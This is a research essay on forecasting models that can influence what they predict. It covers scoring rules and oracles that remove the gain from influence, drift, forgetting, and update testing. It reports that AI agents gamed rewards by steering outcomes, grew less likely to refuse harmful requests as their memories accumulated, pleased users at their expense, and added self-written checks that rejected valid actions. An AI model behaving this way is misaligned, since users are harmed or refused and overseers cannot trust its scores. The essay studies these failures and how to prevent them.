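For a deployed forecaster, the closest equivalent to population-based training is choosing between versions by their live scores. Suppose an operator gives two versions to separate groups of customers, whose decisions respond to forecasts as in the first example. The honest version scores 0.24 and the one that always predicts 100% scores 0.20. The operator keeps the second, even if neither version's training rewarded influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* raises the same concern about selection and adds that a model could learn to search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.

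### Tests with language models

The closest recent experiment is by Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*. They put 15 language models in a simulated market where the agents' forecasts determined the price. Each market had six agents and lasted 50 periods. The asset was worth 60, based on its dividends and the interest rate, and each period's price was

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

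The agents earned more when their forecasts were accurate. They knew that higher forecasts increased demand, but they didn't know the formula or how many other agents there were.

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all keep forecasting 200, the price is about 193, which is close enough to their forecast to earn a small reward. The agents' forecasts can therefore be nearly right even when the price is more than three times what the asset is worth.

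In markets where all six agents used the same model, four of the 15 models produced a price bubble in every run, another did so in 40% of runs, and the other ten never did. When Saxena and colleagues mixed six different models, about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, although only two of those models had produced bubbles in the same-model markets.

Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60 when it was grouped only with copies of itself. When it was grouped with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which tended to form bubbles, it began to predict the others' predictions. This made the market's swings sharper. It earned 535.5 per period, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1 in the same position.

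The experiment shows that accurate forecasts can be rewarded even when they push the outcome away from its sensible value. It doesn't show that any model learned to move the price for its own benefit. The models' weights never changed, and past prices and earnings appeared only in their prompts. A single agent could also move the price only slightly, since raising its forecast by 10 raised the price by about 1.6. Gemini's advantage seems to have come from anticipating what the other agents would do.

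Whether a model gains by influencing outcomes is still an open question. Lee and colleagues, who argue for training forecasting models on a large scale, say that self-fulfilling predictions need further research. The missing experiment is to train a language model on outcomes it can affect and compare it with a copy trained on the same questions but unable to affect the outcomes.

### Testing a forecaster before and after deployment

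A developer could run a version of that experiment in a simulation. The model might predict events at a fictional company, such as whether its newsletter will mention solar power by Friday, and it would have a tool for messaging the staff. In one condition the messages affect the newsletter, and in the other the simulation fixes the outcome in advance. If training makes the model send more messages only in the first condition, it has learned to influence outcomes. If it sends more in both, it may just be using its tools more.

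The developer should record the model's forecast before and after each message it sends. A model that sends a message and then raises its forecast shows the pattern that GRPO would reward. Not finding this pattern is weaker evidence, because a learner can fail to pursue an incentive through limited ability, too little training or luck, as Krueger and colleagues point out.

After deployment, the operator can test whether forecasts are changing events by having the model forecast every question but showing users only a random half of the forecasts. The operator then compares how often events happened for shown and withheld forecasts, separating high forecasts from low ones so that effects in opposite directions do not cancel out.

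This test needs many questions if the effect is small. When rates are near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 1,570 questions in each half. A 20-point difference requires about 100 in each half. Related questions provide less information than independent ones, and users who see a forecast may pass it on to those who don't, which would hide part of the effect.

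A difference would show that the forecasts influence events, but not that the model has learned to exploit this. To check for that, the operator can repeat the comparison with an older version of the model. Training has probably begun to reward influence if the newer version moves events more and its forecasts have become more extreme on those questions but not on questions nobody can affect, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas.

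## Removing the gain from influence

An operator can stop training from rewarding influence in two ways. One is to keep the model from affecting the outcomes it learns from, which loses some useful data but works with existing training methods. The other is to change the score so that the model gains nothing by affecting those outcomes. A good deal of mathematics supports this second method, but hardly any experiments do.

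### Keeping outcomes out of reach

The simplest rule is to reward a rollout only if the event was over before the rollout began. Even a live system can follow this rule if it stores evidence, as EvoForesight does, so that the trainer can start new rollouts after the event. FutureWorld doesn't follow it, because it rewards rollouts made before the event. An older model's forecasts may also have shaped some outcomes, so the operator should record which events users saw forecasts for and leave those events out of training.

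An operator who wants to reward forecasts made in advance can seal them until the event resolves. The seal has to cover all the model's answers about the event. If the model forecasts a merger under seal and then answers a customer's differently worded question about it, that answer may affect the merger. Customers can't use a forecast while it is sealed, so this method works best for questions written only for training.

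The operator can also exclude events that the model or its users could change, such as a customer's product launch, and keep events like tomorrow's temperature. Short forecast horizons also help. A group forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland kept to periods too short for new public health measures to have much effect. But people mostly want forecasts about things they can influence, so excluding those events removes many of the questions that matter most to them.

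None of these measures helps if the model can act while it researches, so it must be limited to read-only tools, such as an archive of stored pages or a browser that blocks forms, posts and payments.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to publish most forecasts and still train on forecasts that had no influence. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that can only answer questions. Theirs is a counterfactual oracle. Usually people read its answer, and it gets a reward of zero whatever happens. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic program waits for the outcome and applies a proper score:

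reward = I × S

Here S is the score, and I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested this with a very small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts stayed hidden, but its error on published forecasts never disappeared. For a company that would have made 6 with no published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate.

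That gap is the main objection to the design, because it predicts what would happen if nobody had the forecast. This may be the right thing to predict for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that fail because somebody acted on them. But for a company deciding how much stock to order, the published figure would be too low.

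Learning is also slow under this design. If FutureWorld published all but a random 5% of its forecasts, its roughly 320 resolved questions a day would yield about 16 training examples. At that rate, collecting the 5,120 questions that Turtel and colleagues used for *Future-as-Label* would take about 320 days.

The guarantee also requires that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer and that nobody asks a second oracle a hidden question, since the first could then be predicting a world influenced by the second. Hidden questions must also resolve, so an oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if doctors sometimes try it without having seen the oracle's forecast.

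Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. A whole-number percentage carries less than seven bits of information, far too little for a persuasive argument, while a page of reasoning carries thousands. But a percentage can still influence the outcome, because a high forecast probability that a bank will fail can start a run on it.

### Scores for forecasts that people read

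For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable proper score can bring the best report as close as the designer likes to an accurate one, provided the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. They use scores that grow exponentially with the forecast. One such score, where higher is better, gives a forecast p

- e^(25p) × (1.04 − p) if the event happens
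- e^(25p) × (0.04 − p) if it does not

In the earlier example, where reporting p gave the event a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p, the Brier score favoured a report of 100%. This score favours a report of 64%, which gives the event a 62% chance, so the gap between the report and the event's probability falls from 20 percentage points to two.

This guarantee requires a very uneven score. A forecasting error of a given size is penalized about 70 times as heavily when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%, and about 270,000 times as heavily at 75% as at 25%. A model trained on this score would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with the same guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily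 small.

Under this score, the forecaster also still prefers some forecasts to others when each would prove accurate. In the bank example, the forecaster would rather announce a 90% chance of a run than a 10% chance. A designer could reverse this preference, but would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

Chan instead proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount for any forecast and penalizing it if an audit finds that it misreported. The pay no longer depends on the outcome, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing it. Combining an audit with a proper score is less effective. Suppose the event has a 70% chance, and each 10-point change in the forecast moves that chance by five points. In Chan's model, a forecaster paid by the Brier score reports 80% under a weak audit and 71% under one with ten times the penalty, but never exactly 70%.

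The auditor needs to know the true probability, but someone who knew it would have little need for the forecaster. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit on an algorithm. Training a model to match market prices is fairly close to such an audit, with the market as auditor, but the model learns the market's mistakes, and the method fails if the forecasts move the market.

Another option is to keep the ordinary score and repeatedly retrain the model on past outcomes, treating each batch as fixed. This can remove exaggeration, but in the bank example the model can converge on forecasting a run.

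### Forecasting each possible decision

A forecast often changes an event by changing somebody's decision. In that case, the forecaster can give a separate probability of the event under each possible decision, much as climate scientists predict temperatures under several levels of emissions.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best Brier score, 0.13, comes from forecasting exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care. Two conditional forecasts, 20% with extra care and 90% without, solve this problem because both stay accurate whatever the hospital decides.

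The conditions have to cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecaster can still influence what the diner orders.

Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new reason to lie. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital gives extra care and the expected Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster says that 95% of patients die even with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast for patients without extra care then has a better expected score, 0.09, and nobody finds out that the 95% was false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score of the usual kind, which treats good and bad outcomes alike, can rule out such lies if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

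The hospital could remove the incentive by sometimes choosing at random. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder show that every option must have some chance of being chosen for honesty to be the only best policy. The scorer then divides each score by the probability of the option taken, so that rare choices count for more. If the hospital withheld care from a random 5% of these patients, their scores would be multiplied by 20. The total expected penalty would be 0.25 for honest forecasts and 0.81 for the lie. But many patients would die from the lack of care, and the heavily weighted cases would make training very noisy. Randomizing makes more sense when all the options are acceptable, as with two wordings of a newsletter.

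### Making two predictors compete

Hudson proposes scoring several predictors against each other. Each one gets its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so with two predictors, whatever one gains the other loses. Steering the decision towards an easier forecast raises both predictors' proper scores equally, so neither gains from it.

In the hospital example, suppose two predictors both know the true risks. For each option, the hospital uses the lower of the two forecast risks of death, and then chooses the better option. The table gives each predictor's forecasts with and without extra care. Each predictor's final score is the other's expected Brier score minus its own, so higher is better.

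| Predictor 1 (with / without) | Predictor 2 (with / without) | Hospital's decision | Expected Brier scores | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 90% | 20% / 90% | Extra care | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0 and 0 |
| 95% / 90% | 95% / 90% | No extra care | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0 and 0 |
| 95% / 90% | 20% / 90% | Extra care | 0.72 and 0.16 | −0.56 and +0.56 |
| 20% / 10% | 20% / 90% | No extra care | 0.73 and 0.09 | −0.64 and +0.64 |

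The lie that raised a single predictor's score now gains nothing, even when both predictors tell it. Either predictor can also gain 0.56 by switching to the truth, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proves that this holds generally for predictors with the same beliefs, and that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this type of competition works.

The weak point is the assumption that both predictors share the same beliefs. Suppose the second predictor has no information and always forecasts 50%, and the hospital averages the two forecasts. The second predictor's Brier score is always 0.25, so it no longer cancels the first predictor's gain from an easier question. If the first predictor is honest, it scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it falsely forecasts a 95% risk with extra care, it leads the hospital to withhold that care and scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

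Two copies of one model avoid most of that problem, and GRPO without the division by σ scores rollouts by Hudson's formula, apart from a constant factor. This is why a rollout in the earlier email example gained nothing from changing the outcome unless it also changed its forecast. But a rollout that has secretly arranged the outcome has information the others lack, so the assumption of shared beliefs fails and influencing the outcome raises its score.

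Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks in an invented world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn how their forecasts changed the decision. Networks trained alone became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the others, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. With joint scoring, both the forecasts and the decisions kept improving. Joint scoring also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. Making two slightly different versions of the network compete removed it faster than training the network where its forecasts had no influence.

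### Rewarding good decisions or ignoring luck

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij) extends the impossibility result. In the hospital example, the forecaster lies only about the option not taken. The paper shows that ordinary proper scores can also reward a false forecast about the option taken if the decision can depend on the forecasts in any way. It offers two ways to avoid this.

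One way to remove the gain is to reward the forecaster mainly for the result of the decision, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. Suppose survival earns 1 point, death earns 0, and the bonus is half of (1 − Brier score). Honest forecasts lead to extra care and earn 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22 on average. The lie earns 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.56. Lying can't raise the total score, because it adds at most 0.5 to the bonus and loses 0.7 through the worse decision.

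The designer has to know how much better the best option is and put a value on every outcome. Hudson objects that people often can't specify their preferences this well, and that an outcome might change those preferences or stop people from reporting them. This score also gives the forecaster a stake in what happens. That may be harmless if the model can only answer questions, but a model with tools would have a reason to influence the outcome.

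The other way out keeps only the part of the Brier score that comes from the forecaster's error and removes the part due to chance, which influence can shrink. If several cases share the same forecast and the same decision, the scorer can estimate the squared error alone. For n cases with forecast f, where a share s of the events happened, the estimate is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

If seven of ten events with a forecast of 60% happen, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimates are right on average. Under this score, the best report in the 0.3 + 0.5p example is the accurate one, 60%.

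The method needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't score a one-off event such as a particular election. It also treats accurate forecasts as equally good, so forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run is as good as forecasting a 10% chance if each forecast would be accurate once made. And a forecaster unsure of the true probability could still gain by making the event certain, because certain events are easy to forecast accurately.

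### The case for a forecaster that only reads

Some researchers would rather build a model that has neither the means nor a reason to influence anything. Levy argues that training on outcomes makes this possible. Developers can already train a model to repeat the expert consensus or give answers that users like, but they have had no general signal for what is true, which outcomes provide. The model can remain read-only until it gives its final answer, and its reward depends only on what happened. Levy thinks a vastly superhuman forecaster of this kind could solve most of the problems people hope to give a superintelligent agent, perhaps more slowly but with less risk of killing everyone.

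Yoshua Bengio makes a related case for a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). He warns that models may pick up goals nobody gave them, both by imitating people and by being rewarded for the effects of their answers. *The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, says that agency depends on the ability to act, the pursuit of goals and intelligence. LawZero plans to limit the first two and increase the third.

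*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. The training data records most text as a claim somebody made, which keeps claims separate from facts, and the predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of the predictor's published answers never update its weights or help decide which version to keep. This would rule out both training on forecasts that customers acted on and choosing between versions by their live scores.

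Levy uses reinforcement learning, while Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor would not use it. Training on past questions at least meets the condition about consequences, provided no earlier forecast affected the outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would take coordinated errors across many answers, that predictors that make such errors are rare, and that nothing in training favours them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also relies on a method for separating claims from facts that so far exists only as a list of requirements.

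### Replies to that case

People act on forecasts, so even a predictor with no goals can cause a bank run. Bengio and colleagues do not deny this and expect the predictor to be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software gets the predictor's estimates of how likely harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the software withholds it. The check may work less well for banks, because if a newspaper's AI forecasts every bank but one, readers may infer that the missing bank is in trouble.

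Many customers also want an AI that acts. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio proposes using the predictor as a safety check on other companies' agents, blocking actions with too high a predicted risk. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the predictor as one of several layers of protection. This makes sense, but its forecasts then determine which actions are taken. As with the hospital, an operator who later trained the predictor on the results would see outcomes only for the actions the predictor had allowed.

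**Research requires actions.** A forecaster has to choose searches, open pages and perhaps run code. Even a search lets the website's owner see what somebody is investigating, and a badly designed site may change something when a visitor opens a link. Using stored pages avoids both problems, but Levy's model forecast better with live tools. Scientist AI puts any necessary actions in separate software that people can inspect. This makes the actions easier to control, but the system as a whole still acts.

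**The most serious objection is that training without influence may not carry over to deployment with it.** A model trained only on settled events has been neither rewarded nor penalized for influencing one. Hudson warns that habits learned from historical data might generalize badly once the model can affect outcomes, which adds to the risks from search and selection described earlier.

The proof by Bengio and colleagues offers only limited reassurance, because it covers harm that requires many coordinated errors, and one exaggerated forecast might be enough to ruin a bank. Even so, a model that was never rewarded for influence seems a safer starting point than one that was.

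### What researchers have tried

Only the simplest remedies have reached language models.

| Remedy | Most realistic test so far |
|---|---|
| Train only on past questions | Language models, in many studies |
| Give the model only search tools and keep its forecasts in the laboratory | Language models, in FutureWorld and EvoForesight |
| Counterfactual oracle | A small neural network and 26 invented companies |
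| Joint scoring | Small neural networks in an invented world |
| Estimate the squared error alone | Simulated data |
| Exponential scores, fixed pay with audits, random decisions, or pay for results with an accuracy bonus | Mathematical proofs |
| Scientist AI | Design requirements and a proof that depends on assumptions |

Even the first two rows provide little evidence about influence. The researchers used those set-ups to obtain clean labels, and don't appear to have checked whether their models would exploit influence if they had it. A developer could test this directly in the simulated company described earlier, by training one copy of a model on forecasts that the staff read and another on forecasts that stay sealed, then giving both copies the messaging tool and comparing what they do with it.

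## Detecting drift after updates

A model can pass every check described so far and still get worse later. Drift takes three forms, and each needs a different response.

| What happens | Sign | Response | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world moves away from what the model learned | A frozen version does worse on fresh questions than it used to | Retire old notes or train on recent questions | Forecasting systems, but there is little of it |
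| Forecasting training erodes other abilities | The new version does worse than the old one on the same general tests | Roll back and train more gently | Mostly science, maths and tool use |
| Repeated updates weaken safety behaviour | The new version refuses fewer harmful requests or is less honest | Roll back and remove the cause | Coding, web and household agents |

Rolling back an update doesn't help when the world has changed, because the older version is usually even more out of date. To find out whether an update caused a drop in performance, an operator can keep an old version running and give both versions the same new questions. If both do worse than last month, the world or the mix of questions has changed. If only the new version does worse, the update is the likely cause.

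### When old lessons stop working

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for EvoForesight's library of written skills, since a skill may mislead once the conditions it was learned under change. For example, a note that a central bank never moves interest rates between scheduled meetings is useful until a financial crisis. They suggest forgetting old skills, giving recent experience more weight and watching for failures, but leave all three for future work.

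Giving recent results more weight leaves less evidence to learn from. Suppose one type of question resolves twice a week, and each result's weight halves every 30 days. The weighted results then carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, far fewer than the 170 or so needed to detect the overconfident forecaster in the earlier example. Reaching 170 would require a half-life of about seven months. Facts about sources and resolution rules can be learned from fewer cases, so they can expire sooner.

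*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* provides the only measurement of how a trained forecaster's performance changes over time. OpenForecaster's scores fell gradually from May to August 2025. The untrained models declined too, and the trained versions stayed ahead of them throughout, so the benefit of training lasted at least four months. Each month had fewer than 100 questions, and the later ones may simply have been harder.

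A change in the mix of questions can look like drift. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models at five points in the life of 150 prediction markets. Its skill score was 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's, so a positive score means the model beat the market. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.167 just after markets opened, −0.136 halfway through and −0.829 just before they closed. The model had not changed, but the market price it was compared with had become much more accurate. Its score also differed by topic, with +0.294 on sports and −0.609 on finance. These figures have no confidence intervals, and each topic had only 30 markets, but the differences are large enough that an operator should compare versions at the same stage and on the same mix of topics.

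### How training erodes other abilities

A model can lose existing abilities when it learns a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The risk depends partly on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, usually written by people or another model, while reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO train it on answers it generates itself.

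*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, chemistry or tool use, then testing them on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. At the same level of skill on the new task, the copies trained with GRPO kept more of their old abilities.

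The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

Here x is a question from the new task, y is an answer written by the original model, and π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to that answer. The distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition test and 71% in the language models.

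The image test shows why the training method affects forgetting. The network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Reinforcement learning strengthened correct labels that the network already tended to give. Supervised fine-tuning taught it an arbitrary set of correct labels, which could be far from its existing outputs. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to those outputs, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

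Later work supports the general pattern but finds exceptions. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model, though it learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence alone did not fully predict how much the model lost. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forgetting under supervised fine-tuning depended on how well the teacher matched the student. A Qwen model imitating a larger Qwen model forgot much less than a Gemma model imitating the same teacher. The Qwen model also beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on a set of difficult science questions.

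*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) presents the strongest challenge and argues that much of the difference comes from the training settings. In one tool-use test, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches gained 1.03 percentage points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In another test, gentler fine-tuning matched GRPO's result on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

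Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on science and then on tool use, which is closer to a system that keeps updating. One version reached 64.26% on tool use but lost much of what it had learned about science. Testing only tool use would have made the update look successful. Gentler settings in the second stage preserved both skills.

A simple calculation helps to explain why small steps are safer. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, show that if a model is already at its best on old tasks, the harm from one small update grows with the square of the update's size. The gain on the new task grows roughly in proportion to the size, so halving the update halves the gain but cuts the harm to a quarter. They also propose adding a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to old tasks:

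penalty = ½ × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,old is its value before the update, and Fᵢ is its estimated importance to earlier tasks.

Systems can also forget when their weights don't change. When Yu and colleagues let a customer-service agent rewrite its own workflow after failing hard tasks, it added so many checks that it began to reject valid actions. A version that had to keep the earlier workflow's main goals and rules scored 52.8% on simple tasks and 33.4% on hard ones, compared with 41.8% and 23.9% without that requirement. In a separate test with limited space for written skills, new number theory skills displaced useful geometry skills. A forecasting memory could lose its notes on elections in the same way during a month of mostly sports questions.

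### What this means for forecasters

The comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning suggest that models trained with GRPO, as in FutureWorld and OpenForecaster, should forget relatively little, and that training a model to imitate a different one, as Forecast-Dojo did, is riskier. But none of these comparisons involved forecasting. Outcomes are much noisier than the answers to maths problems, and that noise could move a forecaster further from the original model for the same gain.

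The closest evidence on calibration is mixed. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning 12 models to improve their probabilistic calibration. Most scored slightly or clearly lower than before on a combined measure of general ability, but four medium and large models scored higher.

Studies that train models to forecast have mostly tested only their forecasting. Han and colleagues trained FutureWorld's models only on yes-or-no questions and found that they also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones over five days, but reported no tests of general ability or safety. OpenForecaster's better calibration carried over to other subjects, but training on one question format may do little for another, even within forecasting. In a smaller experiment with the same base model, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the score for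 open-ended forecasts only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on the same number of open-ended questions raised it to 0.086 (higher is better).

Outcome training has had other side effects, such as garbled reasoning and contradictory forecasts for an event and its opposite, which researchers found only because they looked for them.

### How memories weaken safety

An agent can become less safe even if it remembers nothing but harmless work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven language models build up memories from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. The models' weights never changed. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks the agents carried out. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

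| Model | Before | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The last column shows that longer prompts were not the cause. On household tasks, memories raised the share by 2.6 to 8.9 percentage points for the same five models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the content of the memories, which mostly show how to finish a task and rarely show when to refuse one. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe, and none of the models returned to its starting level as it gained experience. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

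*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had completed three rounds of writing lessons from ordinary software tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

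Memories can also teach an agent to please users at their expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past successes pointed to a bad answer. In one, the agent had earned good ratings by reassuring patients, and the next patient had been shot. Leading models often followed the misleading pattern. Several gave unsafe answers in more than 60% of cases when they had the memories and in none when they didn't. Because the researchers designed the cases to mislead, the results show that the weakness exists but not how often it would matter in normal use.

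The damage can appear suddenly. In a 100-round simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. It had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The researchers used only ten test requests at each check, enough to reveal a collapse but not a small decline. An agent that fails 5% of such requests would pass all ten about 60% of the time.

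### How self-training weakens safety

Changing the weights can have a similar effect, but the decline was more gradual in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. They tested models that had invented coding problems and trained themselves on them, and all of these models became less safe. When the researchers repeated this training for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps, safety trended steadily downward. A computer-use agent that trained on tasks of increasing difficulty stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

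Repairing the damage was difficult. Extra safety training raised one model's safe-response rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Restoring a version from before the decline is more reliable than trying to fix the current one.

No published study appears to have tested whether outcome training makes a forecaster less safe, but it plausibly could. FutureWorld penalises invalid answers, including refusals, as heavily as forecasts that are certain and wrong. It also filters out unsafe questions, so the model never practises refusing. A forecaster that can only read has few ways to act on a harmful request, but the same update could matter in a general assistant that also writes code or sends messages.

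### Why daily updates outrun the test

An operator can compare two versions on the same questions by calculating the difference between their Brier scores on each question and averaging the differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an average change of 0.01 with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.01]² ≈ 3,100 resolved questions.

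FutureWorld gets answers to about 322 of its 500 daily questions in time for training.

| Change in Brier score | Resolved questions needed | Days at 322 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 784 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 3,136 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 12,544 | 39 |

A system that updates every evening will have changed about ten times before the operator knows whether the first update made it 0.01 better or worse.

The result depends heavily on the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 corresponds to two versions that typically disagree by about 20 percentage points on questions with a 50% chance. Versions one day apart probably disagree less. If they disagree by five points, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05, and 196 questions are enough to detect a change of 0.01.

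However, such a small update may change the score by only 0.001, which would take 19,600 questions, or about two months, to detect. An operator who compares each version only with the previous day's could approve thirty updates that each lose this much, for a total loss of 0.03. Comparing the current version with one from a month ago would reveal that loss in about 350 questions, even with the larger standard deviation. The operator should therefore always include an older fixed version in the test.

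A test, especially a small one, can miss a real loss. It's safer to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and approve an update only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a larger one. If the limit is 0.01 and the new version is really as good as the old one, an 80% chance of approval also requires about 3,100 questions.

Safety tests are much faster than tests of forecasting accuracy because nobody has to wait for an outcome. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 95% takes about 280 harmful requests per version, which an operator can run in an afternoon.

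### Releasing an update

Training can continue every day as long as the version that users see changes less often. The following procedure keeps the two separate.

1. **Freeze a candidate.** Save the weights, notes, prompts and tool settings together, and continue training on a separate copy.
2. **Test it on fresh questions.** Run the candidate, the released version and an older fixed version at the same time with the same tools. Use questions whose forecasts no user will see, because choosing versions by live scores can favour one that influences events. Keep the mix of topics and time horizons close to what users ask, and wait until nearly all the questions have resolved.
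3. **Test it on long-horizon questions.** Replay past questions that lasted for months and opened after the last training outcome. Also record forecasts on open questions and keep scoring them after the release, since a weakness may take months to appear.
4. **Test its general abilities.** Use the same tests every time, including writing, coding, factual questions and following instructions.
5. **Test its safety behaviour.** Include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound risky, and questions where the honest answer is that the model doesn't know. Run these with the notes switched on and off.
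6. **Compare the results with limits set in advance.** Release the candidate if it stays within all of them. Otherwise keep the released version, or go back to an earlier one if the problem has already reached users.

Joshi and colleagues offer a useful rule, which is to set a maximum loss of earlier abilities and pick the candidate that gains the most without exceeding it. They measure the loss as an average over nine categories, two of which concern safety. A one-point limit on that average would still allow refusals to fall by nine points if nothing else changed, so safety tests need their own limits.

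The ten-day test also limits how often the notes can change. One bad lesson can alter an agent's behaviour immediately, so if the model keeps editing its notes during the test, the operator is no longer testing the system that users will get, even with the weights frozen. The operator can keep new notes in a separate file until the next candidate. An urgent correction, such as a source's new address, can go out sooner, after a person has read it and the safety tests have run again.

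### Keeping records for notes and weights

The operator can roll back an update only if they know what went into each version. The record for the weights should include the version they came from, the training settings, and every question, outcome and rollout in the update. The record for each note should include its full text, its earlier wordings, the resolved questions that support it, the model that wrote it and the date it was last checked. Every forecast should carry the version numbers of the weights and the notes, and a list of the notes the model read.

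These records are most useful when a recorded outcome turns out to be false, as with the altered map of Ukraine. The operator can use them to find every note that relied on the outcome and every update that trained on it. Deleting those notes may not be enough, because the model may have written other notes after reading them, or trained on forecasts that used them. The safest course is to restore the last version from before the error and repeat the later updates without the false outcome.

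The operator should normally roll back the weights and notes together, because notes written for the newer model may refer to tools the older one lacks or correct a habit it doesn't have. The operator should also set aside any unresolved forecasts from the withdrawn version. Otherwise, as those forecasts resolve over the following weeks, the system will train the restored model on the behaviour the operator has just removed.
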